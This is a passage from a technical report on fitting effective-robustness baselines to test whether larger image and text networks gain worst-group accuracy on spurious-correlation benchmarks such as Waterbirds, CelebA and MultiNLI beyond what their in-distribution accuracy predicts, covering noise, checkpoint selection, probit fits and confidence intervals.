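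Random error in in-distribution accuracy, plotted on the horizontal axis, flattens the fitted line. The line then runs too low at the right-hand end, so the most accurate networks, which are often the largest, appear to beat it. Noise could therefore make large networks appear to have a small surplus when they have none. This effect should be minor on Waterbirds and MultiNLI if the networks cover several points of in-distribution accuracy. On CelebA, the standard error of mean accuracy is about a fifth of the 0.75-point gap above, so a surplus there may be due to noise.

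### The minimum of several noisy groups

Measured worst-group accuracy tends to fall below the true value, because a group whose estimate is low by chance is more likely to be picked as the worst. If the groups have the same true accuracy and the same standard error, the expected minimum is too low by 0.56 standard errors for two groups, 1.03 for four and 1.42 for eight.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied related measures from algorithmic fairness research, such as the gap between the best and worst groups. They simulated 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 equal-sized groups. Every measure they tried exaggerated the true differences, and did so more as the number of groups grew.

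For standard training on CelebA, the bias is close to zero, because accuracy on blond men is so far below accuracy on the other groups that chance variation in those groups cannot change which group is worst. The bias appears when a network does about equally well on several groups, which is more likely for better networks. It therefore slightly lowers their measured worst-group accuracy and could hide a small surplus for larger models.

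Bootstrapping does not remove the bias. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* gets an interval by taking the worst group within each resample, but each resample adds a second round of noise. Lum and colleagues tested ordinary bootstrap intervals for the variance of accuracy between groups, using 100 groups that all had the same true accuracy. None of the 1,000 nominal 95% intervals contained the true value. Having only four groups, one of them clearly the worst, is a much easier case. The correction from Lum and colleagues applies to the variance, so it does not correct the bias in a minimum.

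*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) offers a simple way to show the uncertainty in worst-group accuracy. It takes the minimum across groups twice, once after adding 1.64 standard errors to each group's accuracy and once after subtracting them. The two minimums can come from different groups, which indicates that it is uncertain which group is worst. Another option is to identify the worst group on the validation set and report its accuracy on the test set.

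### Seeds and checkpoints

Training is also random. The seed sets things like the order of the training examples, and two runs that differ only in their seed can have quite different worst-group accuracies. For standard training on Waterbirds, Yang and colleagues report 69.1% with a standard deviation of 4.7 points over three seeds, and Izmailov and colleagues report 68.9% with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. LaBonte and colleagues also use three seeds, and their error bars show one standard deviation.

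More seeds reduce this variation but not the test-set error, because every run is tested on the same 180 blond men. An error bar based only on seeds therefore understates the uncertainty about the networks' accuracy on blond men in general.

A larger source of variation is the choice of when to stop. Sagawa and colleagues trained the same pretrained ResNet-50 in several ways, all with standard training:

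- On Waterbirds, 300 passes through the data gave an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. A single pass gave 93.8% and 6.7%.
- On CelebA, 50 passes gave 94.8% and 41.1%, while a single pass gave 94.6% and 25.0%. The average barely moved, and the worst group lost 16 points.
- On MultiNLI, where the network was a BERT, stopping early made almost no difference to either figure.

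On Waterbirds, the worst group's own 53-point gain accounts for only 0.6 of the 3.5-point gain in average accuracy, so the overlap between the two measures is a minor part of the change even here. On CelebA, two checkpoints (saved versions) of one network can have almost the same in-distribution accuracy but different worst-group accuracy. A series of networks that stopped at different stages of training could therefore easily show a trend unrelated to size.

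Many papers, including *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022), choose the checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. This raises worst-group accuracy even for standard training. When Sagawa and colleagues searched over settings and stopping times in this way, it rose from 60.0% to 63.7% on Waterbirds and from 41.1% to 47.8% on CelebA.

The rule needs group labels, which the developer in question does not have. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) notes that on Waterbirds the rule also uses information about the test mix, because the validation set has the same balanced backgrounds as the test set. Sagawa and colleagues explain that they chose a balanced validation set to get stable comparisons between methods, and they expect tuning to be noisier with a skewed one. Even the balanced set has only 133 waterbirds on land, so the standard error for that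 group is about 4 points at 60% accuracy.

For six datasets, Yang and colleagues compared the worst-group accuracy of checkpoints chosen by several selection rules with that of the best possible checkpoint. Choosing by overall validation accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the best on average and 18.6 points below on CelebA. Choosing by accuracy on the worst class, which needs only class labels, reduced the gap to 1.8 points on average and 5.0 on CelebA. These figures pool many training methods, so the gap for standard training alone may differ.

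The differences are even larger with class balancing. On CelebA with upsampling, Izmailov and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 46.1% at the end of training, but 76.8% with early stopping on worst-group validation accuracy (standard deviation 7.7 points over three runs). LaBonte and colleagues did not stop early because they wanted to measure overfitting, so results from the two papers should not be plotted together.

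To compare networks of different sizes, the sensible default is to apply the same rule to every network and use no group labels, for example by training for a fixed, long time or by choosing the best ordinary validation accuracy. Choosing by worst-group validation accuracy shows how well each network could do if someone tuned it with group labels. That is worth knowing, but a developer who has such labels can measure worst-group accuracy directly and has less need to predict it.

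### What to record for each model

- The accuracy on every group, with the number of test examples. Anyone can then recompute whichever average they need, including one without the worst group.
- The in-distribution accuracy from the same checkpoint, and the weights behind it.
- The rule that chose the checkpoint and the training settings, including whether it used group labels.
- The result for each seed, not only the mean.
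- The prediction for each test image, which allows paired comparisons between networks.
- The number of parameters, the architecture, the pretraining data, and the final training accuracy.
- The version of the benchmark, meaning the grouping used for CivilComments and whether Waterbirds has its original labels, some of which are wrong, or corrected ones.

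## Fitting the line and measuring what it leaves unexplained

The baseline is the worst-group accuracy to expect at a given in-distribution accuracy. It comes from a line fitted to the measured accuracies of many networks, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and worst-group accuracy on the vertical axis.

### Relative and effective robustness

The method comes from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, which defines a baseline function $\beta(x)$ as the accuracy expected on a shifted test set from an ordinary model with standard accuracy $x$.

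With worst-group accuracy (WGA) in place of shifted accuracy and in-distribution accuracy (ID) in place of standard accuracy, the two measures are

$$\tau = \text{WGA}(\text{large}) - \text{WGA}(\text{small}), \qquad \rho(f) = \text{WGA}(f) - \beta(\text{ID}(f))$$

Here $\rho$ is effective robustness and $\tau$ is the raw gain, which the paper calls relative robustness. The paper uses $\tau$ to compare a model with and without a robustness technique. In this report, the "technique" is extra size.

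Miller and colleagues write the baseline as

$$\beta(x) = \Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(x) + b\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, $a$ is the slope and $b$ is the offset. The inverse function $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transform. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. To fit the baseline, one transforms both accuracies of every baseline model, runs an ordinary least-squares regression, and transforms the predictions back to percentages. The reason for the transform is that accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line through raw percentages can hold only over a limited range. The 2020 paper used the logit, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, and so did Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. The two scales usually give nearly the same line.

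The raw gain then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\tau = \underbrace{\beta(\text{ID}_{\text{large}}) - \beta(\text{ID}_{\text{small}})}_{\text{predicted by in-distribution accuracy}} + \underbrace{\rho(\text{large}) - \rho(\text{small})}_{\text{left unexplained}}$$

The right-hand term is the quantity of interest. The large model's effective robustness alone is not enough, because the small model may also have been above the line.

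### What the large comparisons found

The 2020 study evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. It fitted the baseline only to the 78 standard models, which were trained on ordinary ImageNet alone, without robustness techniques. On ImageNetV2, which contains new photographs collected by the original procedure, the line explained essentially all the variation in accuracy among standard models ($r^2 = 1.00$). It explained 95% on ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes, and 83% on a small set of frames from YouTube videos.

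Better architectures moved models along the line but rarely off it. Most robustness techniques did no better on these natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, but this didn't help reliably. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes scored 2.1 points above the ImageNetV2 line, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images scored 0.2 points below it.

The appendix lists effective robustness for every model, which makes it possible to read off a size series. These are the plain ResNets:

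| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | +0.5 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | +0.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −0.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 0.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | +0.3 |

Accuracy rises by 8.5 points, but effective robustness shows no clear trend. The standard EfficientNets, another family graded by size, behave similarly from B0 to B5, with deviations between −0.8 and +0.2. On ImageNetV2, then, larger models gain about as much as their in-distribution accuracy predicts. ImageNetV2 is a much milder shift than Waterbirds, though.

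Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. On the probit scale, the line had an $R^2$ of 0.996 for ImageNetV2, between 0.991 and 0.997 for four alternative test sets for CIFAR-10 (a collection of small images in ten classes), and 0.984 for the worst region of FMoW. They also varied model size, regularisation, training time and the amount of training data one at a time. Each change moved models along the same line on both FMoW and CIFAR-10. This is the best evidence for the view that larger networks do better on shifted test sets only as much as their in-distribution accuracy predicts.

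They also report where the pattern breaks:

- On Camelyon17, which asks whether a tissue sample from an unseen hospital contains a tumour, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on the new hospital.
- When the researchers added plain Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, $R^2$ fell to 0.44. With noise that had the same covariance as the images it was 0.93.
- On iWildCam, which uses wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch.

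So we should check whether a line fits on each benchmark. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for shifts like CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, the baseline formula holds to within one percentage point for every model trained in the standard way on the same data, but they do not claim this for distribution shifts in general.

### A worked example on MultiNLI

Izmailov and colleagues report in-distribution and worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI for four text networks. These are the Base and Large sizes of BERT and of DeBERTa, a later design. A least-squares fit to the four pairs of accuracies on the probit scale has a slope of 1.35 and an offset of −0.83. The last two columns are computed from this fit.

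| Network | In-distribution | Worst group | Predicted worst group | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 82.3% | 66.1% | 66.3% | −0.2 |
| BERT-Large | 84.6% | 70.6% | 70.7% | −0.1 |
| DeBERTa-Base | 88.9% | 80.4% | 79.3% | +1.1 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 90.2% | 81.2% | 82.0% | −0.8 |

From BERT-Base to DeBERTa-Large, in-distribution accuracy rises 7.9 points and worst-group accuracy rises 15.1. The fitted line predicts a worst-group rise of 15.7 points, so there is no robustness gain beyond the prediction. A logit fit gives the same predictions to within a tenth of a point.

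The line should come from models other than the ones under test. If we fit it to the two BERTs alone, the slope is 1.37 and the predictions for the DeBERTas are 79.3% and 82.0%, the same as before. This agreement deserves some suspicion, because a line always fits two points exactly.

Increasing size alone gives less consistent results. Worst-group accuracy rose 4.5 points from BERT-Base to BERT-Large, close to the 4.4 the line predicts, but only 0.8 points from DeBERTa-Base to DeBERTa-Large, where the line predicts 2.7. Four models are too few to do more than illustrate the arithmetic, however, and the fit is far less certain than its $R^2$ of 0.985 suggests. With two degrees of freedom, the conventional 95% interval for the slope runs from about 0.85 to 1.85.

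One has to report the raw gain alongside effective robustness because a model that has been made worse can still have high effective robustness. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a good model with a random classifier produces a model above the line. For example, if random guesses among the three labels replace DeBERTa-Large's answers on half the examples, its in-distribution accuracy falls to 61.8% and its worst-group accuracy to 57.3%. The line predicts a worst-group accuracy of 33.4% at 61.8% in-distribution, so the damaged model has an effective robustness of almost +24 points, but its relative robustness is −24 points.

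In the 2020 study, networks trained to resist tiny worst-case changes to pixels had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of consistency across video frames. But the ResNet-50s among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, meaning they were on average less accurate on that test than an ordinary ResNet-50.

### Why a line can arise

Miller and colleagues prove that a line appears in a simple Gaussian setting. Inputs with label $y = \pm 1$ are normally distributed around $y\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. Under the shift, the mean becomes $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction and $\beta$ is here just a constant, and the standard deviation becomes $\gamma\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has

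$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}) = \frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}, \qquad \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}') = \frac{\alpha\,\theta\cdot\mu + \beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta}{\gamma\sigma\|\theta\|}$$

In high dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed $\theta$, so the $\Delta$ term almost vanishes and the second quantity is $\alpha/\gamma$ times the first. Every classifier then falls on one line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$.

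The proof requires $\Delta$ to be independent of the classifier. Miller and colleagues note that an adversary with knowledge of the models could choose a direction that breaks the linear relationship. Minority groups are closer to this adversarial case than to a random shift, because the network learns from the training data to use the background, and the minority test images reverse that feature.

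*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) instead explains the trends by how often models agree. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time on a two-way choice would agree on 82% of cases if their errors were independent. Mania and Sra assume that real models agree more often than independent errors would produce, as earlier experiments had found, and show that a linear trend must then follow unless the shift is large. It is also doubtful that this result applies to a group that contradicts the training correlation, since such a group may count as a large shift.

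#### A model with two signals

A toy model makes it clearer what a line on a spurious-correlation benchmark can and cannot mean. It is only an illustration, with two equally common classes and no claim to describe a real network. Suppose the network adds up a core signal of strength $c$, which always favours the correct label, a spurious signal of strength $s$, and Gaussian noise with variance 1. In the majority groups the spurious signal also favours the correct label, and in the minority groups it favours the wrong one. Therefore

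$$\text{majority accuracy} = \Phi(c+s), \qquad \text{minority accuracy} = \Phi(c-s)$$

On the probit scale, a network is at the point $(c+s,\; c-s)$, which is $2s$ below the diagonal. How the point moves as networks improve depends on how $s$ changes with $c$. In each row of the table, a larger network raises majority accuracy from 93.3% to 97.7%.

| Spurious signal | Small network ($c$, $s$) | Minority accuracy | Large network ($c$, $s$) | Minority accuracy |
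|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.0, 0.5 | 69.1% | 1.5, 0.5 | 84.1% |
| Half the core signal | 1.0, 0.5 | 69.1% | 1.33, 0.67 | 74.8% |
| 1.5 times the core signal | 0.6, 0.9 | 38.2% | 0.8, 1.2 | 34.5% |
| Falling | 1.0, 0.5 | 69.1% | 1.7, 0.3 | 91.9% |

If $s$ is fixed, the networks fall on a line with slope 1 and a constant probit gap of $2s$. The gap in percentage points shrinks from 24 to 14, although the strength of the spurious signal does not change.

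If better networks pick up both signals in proportion, so that $s = kc$, the slope is $(1-k)/(1+k)$, or one third for $k = 0.5$. When $k$ exceeds 1, the slope is negative, and every gain on the majority comes with a loss on the minority. Such reversals occur with trained models. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features can be enough to cause them.

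In the last row, $s$ falls as $c$ rises. The larger network is 7.8 points above the line for baseline networks that all have $s = 0.5$ (91.9% against 84.1%). This pattern would appear if larger models relied less on the spurious feature and the baseline networks did not.

The proviso matters because effective robustness is measured relative to the baseline. A network on the line may still rely heavily on the spurious feature. The large network in the second row relies on it more than the small one does, but its effective robustness is zero if the other networks follow the same rule. If every network that gets more accurate also relies less on the background, whether the improvement came from size, architecture or longer training, a large network that relies on it less will also be on the line. The test can show that size has an effect that other ways of reaching the same accuracy do not,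 but it cannot show how much a network uses the background.

The slope does not settle that either. In the toy model, a slope of 1.35, like the one on MultiNLI, would mean the spurious signal weakens by about 0.15 for each unit of core signal gained. But the horizontal axis on MultiNLI is in-distribution accuracy, which includes the minority groups. With $s$ fixed at 1, so that reliance does not change, and a minority share of 5%, the toy model already gives a slope of 1.4 to 1.5 against in-distribution accuracy.

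Real benchmarks may not give a straight line. Liang and colleagues trained 500 models on each of six datasets and plotted minority accuracy against majority accuracy. After the probit transform, the plots were still curved on the three datasets with a spurious correlation, including Waterbirds, but became linear on the three without one. A straight line fitted to curved data leaves surpluses at one end or in the middle that have nothing to do with model size, so it is worth plotting the residuals against in-distribution accuracy before interpreting them.

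### Choosing the baseline models

Choosing the baseline models takes most of the judgment in this method, and the MultiNLI numbers are a good example of how much depends on that choice.

Fitting the line to the models being tested makes their deviations look smaller, because each model pulls the line towards itself. Models at the ends pull hardest, and the largest network is usually at an end. A line through the other three networks predicts 83.2% for DeBERTa-Large, so its effective robustness is −2.0 rather than −0.8. The 2020 study avoided this problem for robustness techniques by fitting the line only to standard models. The equivalent for a question about size is to fit the line to networks of roughly constant size whose accuracies vary for other reasons, such as architecture, training length or regularisation.

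Fitting the baseline requires models with a wide range of accuracies. Shi and colleagues widened the range by training models on random subsets of the data. This is risky for minority groups, because a tenth of the Waterbirds training set would contain only five or six waterbirds on land.

The baseline must also cover the accuracies of the models under test. Izmailov and colleagues trained other versions of BERT-Base on MultiNLI, changing the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or the pretraining text. I fitted a probit line to six of these runs, five with weight decays of 0, 1, 3, 10 and 30 and one with multilingual pretraining. I left out one run from random weights and one with a weight decay of 100, which barely learned. The line has a slope of 1.94 and an $R^2$ of 0.997. It predicts worst-group accuracies of 83.5% for DeBERTa-Base and 86.7% for DeBERTa-Large, and the models fall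 3.1 and 5.5 points below these predictions.

The six baseline networks are all the same size and satisfy the rule about using separate models, but their in-distribution accuracies run only from 57.0% to 82.3%. The DeBERTas are near 90%, and it is unclear from these data whether the line continues that far. The 2020 study includes an extreme case in which the line does not continue, a test set called ImageNet-A that contains only images one ResNet-50 got wrong. Networks weaker than a ResNet-50 are close to chance on it, and above that level each extra point of ImageNet accuracy brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. If a line were fitted to the weaker networks, all the stronger ones would appear to have very large effective robustness.

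Short baselines have the same problem for a different reason. In another set of runs by Izmailov and colleagues, BERT-Base's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.1 points over three seeds. If BERT-Large had scored 1.1 points higher, the line through the two BERT models would predict 85.2% for DeBERTa-Large instead of 82.0%. If it had scored 1.1 points lower, the line would predict 78.5%. Seed variation in BERT-Large alone can therefore move DeBERTa-Large from 2.7 points above the line to 4.0 points below it.

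#### Noise on the horizontal axis

How much sampling error in in-distribution accuracy flattens the line is easy to work out. Least squares multiplies the true slope, on average, by

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{variance of true accuracies}}{\text{variance of true accuracies} + \text{variance of the noise}}$$

with all accuracies on the probit scale. Suppose the noise variance is a tenth of the true variance. Then $\lambda = 0.91$, and a true slope of 1.35 comes out at about 1.23. Over the range of the four MultiNLI networks, this would put the most accurate one about 0.6 points above the line and the least accurate one about 0.8 points below it. Size would appear to have earned a surplus of 1.4 points.

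A useful check is to regress in-distribution accuracy on worst-group accuracy and invert the slope. Under this kind of noise, the true slope lies between the inverted slope and the original, at least with many models. On MultiNLI the two are 1.35 and 1.37, so the choice of axis makes little difference there. Where they are far apart, a surplus that appears with only one of them is not evidence of a real gain. Averaging several seeds per network also helps reduce the noise.

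#### Clusters by family

Networks from one family tend to cluster on the plot. If a baseline contains two clusters, the line mostly joins their centres, so its slope describes the difference between the families, not the effect of size within either. On MultiNLI, the slope between the two BERTs is 1.37, and between the two DeBERTas it is 0.41. The overall slope of 1.35 does not show this difference because most of the spread in the data is between BERT and DeBERTa.

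On iWildCam, pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch fall on separate lines, so fitting one line to both would make one group look robust and the other fragile. When the families also differ in pretraining data, the choice of in-distribution test set can reverse which group looks more robust, as Shi and colleagues showed for ImageNet models and models trained on captioned photographs.

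The simplest way to account for differences between families is to give each family its own offset and let them share a slope. A large network's effective robustness is then its deviation from its own family's trend. With enough networks per family, one can also fit each family separately and check whether the slopes agree. If they don't, a single line can't serve as the baseline for all families.

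### Intervals and a rule for reading the result

The 2020 study put a confidence band around its line by drawing 1,000 bootstrap samples of the baseline models, refitting the line to each, and taking the range that contained 95% of the refitted lines. This band measures how precisely the data fix the line's position, but ordinary models usually fall further from the line than that. ResNet-50, a very common network, misses the ImageNetV2 line by 0.8 points, so a new network 0.8 points above that line is no surprise, even if the band is narrow. The comparison also has to account for the scatter of the baseline models.

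For a question about size, the bootstrap should target the change in effective robustness from the small network to the large one. Each repetition would do the following:

- Draw test examples with replacement within each group, and use the same draw for every network.
- Draw whole families of baseline models, since networks in a family are not independent, and refit the line.
- Draw one training seed for each network, and recompute the two effective robustness values and their difference.

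The interval is the middle 95% of the differences. These estimates need a reasonable number of models. With only four, one resample in 64 picks the same network four times, so it has no defined slope. The correlation is also uncertain with so few models. A Fisher interval, which transforms the correlation $r$ to $\text{artanh}(r)$ and uses a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, gives a range of roughly 0.7 to 1.0 for the four MultiNLI networks, even though the observed value is 0.99. With 78 networks and a correlation of 0.90, the range is 0.85 to 0.94.

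Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, kept adding models until one more changed the correlation by less than 1%, which took 610 models on Camelyon17. A study of a few architectures can use fewer if the expected surplus is large, but it should not treat a high $R^2$ from ten networks as conclusive. They also found that even when the overall line is strong, more accurate models can do worse on large subsets of the test examples. This is a further reason to compute the line for the worst group itself and not for a broad shifted test set.

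Before plotting anything, one should decide how large a surplus would matter, say two points or a quarter of the raw gain. One can then compare the interval for the change in effective robustness with the raw gain.

| Raw gain | Change in effective robustness | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Interval entirely above zero | The larger network gains more than its in-distribution accuracy predicts |
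| Positive | Interval includes zero and excludes any surplus that matters | In-distribution accuracy accounts for the gain |
| Positive | Interval includes zero and also surpluses that matter | Undecided; more baseline models, seeds or test examples are needed |
| Positive | Interval entirely below zero | The larger network gains less than predicted |
| Zero or negative | Anything | There is no gain to explain, and a positive change may only reflect a lower in-distribution accuracy |

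A result in the top row should also hold when the baseline is fitted with the axes swapped, when it includes family offsets, and when it excludes any network outside the range of the others. If the result holds under only one of these choices, "undecided" is the fairer reading.

The MultiNLI results are inconclusive by this rule. Effective robustness changes by +0.1 points from BERT-Base to BERT-Large and by −1.9 points from DeBERTa-Base to DeBERTa-Large. If every network varies between seeds as much as BERT-Base does, each change has a 95% margin of error of about three points from seed noise alone.

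## The line across architectures under standard training

Four MultiNLI networks are too few to settle the question. The most direct evidence on whether worst-group accuracy follows in-distribution accuracy across architectures comes from image classification. In 2022, Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned 78 networks on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA, 40 on FMoW and 40 on CXR-14, and plotted each network's worst-group accuracy against its mean accuracy.

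### One recipe for every network

The oldest network in the comparison is AlexNet, from 2012. The others include VGG, ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, four sizes of the convolutional network ConvNeXt, vision transformers (ViTs) from small to huge, and BEiT. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and lets each patch use information from all the others. BEiT is a transformer that learns by filling in hidden patches. Some networks were pretrained on ImageNet-1k, the standard set of about 1.3 million photographs, and others on the larger ImageNet-22k, with or without labels.

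Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned every network on a given dataset with the same settings. On Waterbirds they trained for 100 passes through the data in batches of 32, and on the other three datasets for 20 passes in batches of 100. The starting learning rate was always 0.003. They adapted these settings from earlier work and did not tune them. They trained without group labels, but on CXR-14 they reweighted the classes because few of the training images show pneumothorax.

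With a fixed training recipe, group labels don't influence the choice of settings, so no network gets more tuning for worst-group accuracy than another. But the recipe suits some architectures better than others.

| Benchmark | Networks | Slope | $r^2$ | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 40 | 1.1 | 0.9 | Linear |
| CXR-14 | 40 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Roughly linear |
| Waterbirds | 78 | 8.3 | 0.9 | No trend among many networks near 20% |
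| CelebA | 78 | 3.9 | 0.9 | No trend among the best networks |

The slope is the change in worst-group accuracy (AUC on CXR-14) associated with a one-point change in mean accuracy (or AUC). Izmailov and colleagues fitted these lines to raw percentages, not on the probit scale. Three of the four benchmarks have the same $r^2$ to one decimal place, but only one of them looks linear, so $r^2$ is a poor guide to whether a line is the right baseline.

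### Reading the four slopes

FMoW behaves as Miller and colleagues found with their own networks. A network that gains ten points of average accuracy gains about eleven in its worst region. FMoW has no shortcut that misleads a network in one region, so a better satellite classifier is better in every region.

On CXR-14 the slope is below one. About 40% of the sick patients in the validation set have no chest drain, and their AUC makes up the same share of the overall AUC. If the test set is similar and the patients without a drain are always the worse group, each additional point of overall AUC comes with a gain of 0.7 points for them and about 1.2 points for the patients with a drain. Better networks would then improve more on the patients whom doctors have already treated. That could mean that better networks make better use of the drain, although noise in the overall AUC would also flatten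 the slope.

The Waterbirds slope of 8.3 is steep in large part because the networks' mean accuracies all fall between about 90% and 100%. At this slope, 2.2 points of extra mean accuracy would fully predict the 18-point gain in worst-group accuracy that Pham and colleagues found between ResNet-18 and ResNet-152. The line also cannot continue for long, because a network with 89% worst-group accuracy would reach 100% after gaining another 1.3 points of mean accuracy.

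The Waterbirds comparison shows that worst-group accuracy is related to mean accuracy, but it cannot rule out a moderate extra gain for larger networks. If the 78 networks were spread evenly between 20% and 89%, their worst-group accuracies would have a standard deviation of about 20 points. An $r^2$ of 0.9 would then leave deviations from the line with a standard deviation of about 6 points, or anything from 4.5 to 8 because the printed $r^2$ is rounded. A large network that beat the line by five points would therefore be quite ordinary.

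### Where the line fails

Many of the Waterbirds networks have a worst-group accuracy near 20%, far below the 50% expected from chance, whatever their mean accuracy. Their worst group is probably waterbirds on land, as it usually is under standard training. Their mean accuracies differ because of the other three groups, which carry almost 99% of the weight. In the two-signal model of the previous section, minority accuracy depends only on the difference between the core signal and the spurious signal, so it stays constant when both grow by equal amounts. Moving to the probit scale would not remove the flat pattern, because networks with equal worst-group accuracy stay level under any rescaling of the axes.

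Poor tuning is one likely cause. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that their default settings were suboptimal for some of the ViTs and led to poor results. On Waterbirds, bad settings can push a network off the line, whereas changes of training setup in Miller and colleagues' FMoW experiments only moved networks along it. When Sagawa and colleagues cut the training of a ResNet-50 from 300 passes to one, its average accuracy fell by 3.5 points and its worst-group accuracy by 53. A slope of 8.3 predicts a worst-group fall of only 29 points, so undertraining alone moved the network 24 points down relative to the line. A badly chosen learning rate might do something similar.

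The bend may also be a general feature of data with minority groups. Liang and colleagues found curved relations on three datasets with a spurious correlation. They point out that choosing randomly between a weak network's answers and a strong one's can produce any point on the straight line between their accuracies in raw percentages, depending on the probability of choosing each. Trained networks fall well away from that line. On the cat-and-dog dataset MetaShift, the curve also appeared among models trained with methods meant to improve robustness, so standard training is not its only cause. If the true relation on Waterbirds is flat at low accuracy and steep at higher accuracy, a single straight line gives the wrong baseline at both ends.

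On CelebA, the line fails among the most accurate networks. The network with the best worst-group accuracy (51%) is a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet-1k. ConvNeXt-XLarge has about eight times as many parameters and is 0.75 points ahead in mean accuracy, but it did worse on the worst group. The line, with a slope of 3.9, predicts that it should be 2.9 points ahead there. Relative to the line, the larger network is therefore at least 2.9 points behind the smaller one.

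This is weak evidence against size, because noise can easily produce a gap like that. Izmailov and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CelebA three times and got a worst-group accuracy of 44.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points between runs. If twenty networks had the same true accuracy and this much noise, the best score would be about 3.9 points above the true value on average. The ResNet-101 was the best of 78 networks, so luck could have raised its score even more.

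Noise can also explain why the trend disappears among the best CelebA networks. If their mean accuracies were spread evenly over the 0.75 points between the ResNet-101 and the ConvNeXt, and the slope of 3.9 held exactly, mean accuracy would account for a standard deviation of only 0.8 points in worst-group accuracy, against 2.1 from the random seed. The expected $r^2$ would be about 0.14, even before counting the error from testing on only 180 blond men. The CelebA results therefore can't show whether the line holds among the best networks.

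After last-layer retraining, the same networks fall close to a straight line on both Waterbirds and CelebA. Their departures from a line under standard training therefore seem to come mostly from how the last layer weighs the features, not from backbones that fail to represent the bird or the hair.

### Are vision transformers an exception?

In 2022, *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* seemed to show that transformers have higher worst-group accuracy than their in-distribution accuracy predicts. If so, a single line would not fit all networks. The paper's ViT-B/16, a transformer with 86 million parameters, reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.3% on Waterbirds. Its best convolutional network, a wide ResNet from the Big Transfer (BiT) family with 211 million parameters, reached 80.5%. Both were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which is roughly the same collection as ImageNet-22k.

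The paper's explanation is that transformers learn more from the few training images that break the correlation. To test this, the researchers removed some of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land before fine-tuning a small ViT and a small BiT. Both models did worse with fewer of these images, but the BiT declined faster and was close to random guessing with about five left.

Izmailov and colleagues tested a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-Large, pretrained on ImageNet-22k and then on ImageNet-1k. It reached 88.9%. The 0.4-point difference from the ViT is too small to be meaningful, given that the ViT's score had a standard deviation of 1.95 points over three runs. They also saw no qualitative difference between transformers and convolutional networks in their plots.

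The ConvNeXt result shows that a network does not need to be a transformer to do this well on Waterbirds, but it does not establish that the two kinds of network follow the same line. Two networks with equal worst-group accuracy can fall on opposite sides of the line if their in-distribution accuracies differ. The ConvNeXt is also more than twice as large as the ViT, so the comparison does not control for size.

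#### Deviations for the six networks

The transformer paper reports average accuracies, so one can calculate deviations for its six networks with ImageNet-21k pretraining. A line fitted to all six on the probit scale has a slope of 1.07, an offset of −0.83 and an $R^2$ of 0.92. The last column is the share of image pairs on which the network gave the same answer when the researchers moved a bird between land and water backgrounds.

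| Network | Parameters | Average | Worst group | Deviation from line | Consistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti/16 | 5.6M | 89.5% | 71.7% | +2.1 | 77.6% |
| ViT-S/16 | 21.8M | 96.3% | 85.5% | −0.5 | 93.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.1M | 96.8% | 89.3% | +2.0 | 93.9% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 23.5M | 92.1% | 75.1% | 0.0 | 88.9% |
| BiT-M-R101x1 | 42.5M | 94.1% | 77.5% | −2.4 | 92.2% |
| BiT-M-R50x3 | 211M | 94.9% | 80.5% | −1.6 | 92.9% |

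The gap in worst-group accuracy between ViT-B/16 and the largest BiT is 8.8 points. The line predicts 5.3 of these from average accuracy, leaving 3.5 to be explained by architecture, training recipe and chance. This remainder depends on the baseline. A line fitted to the three BiTs alone puts ViT-B/16 5.1 points above its prediction, but that means extrapolating from only three points.

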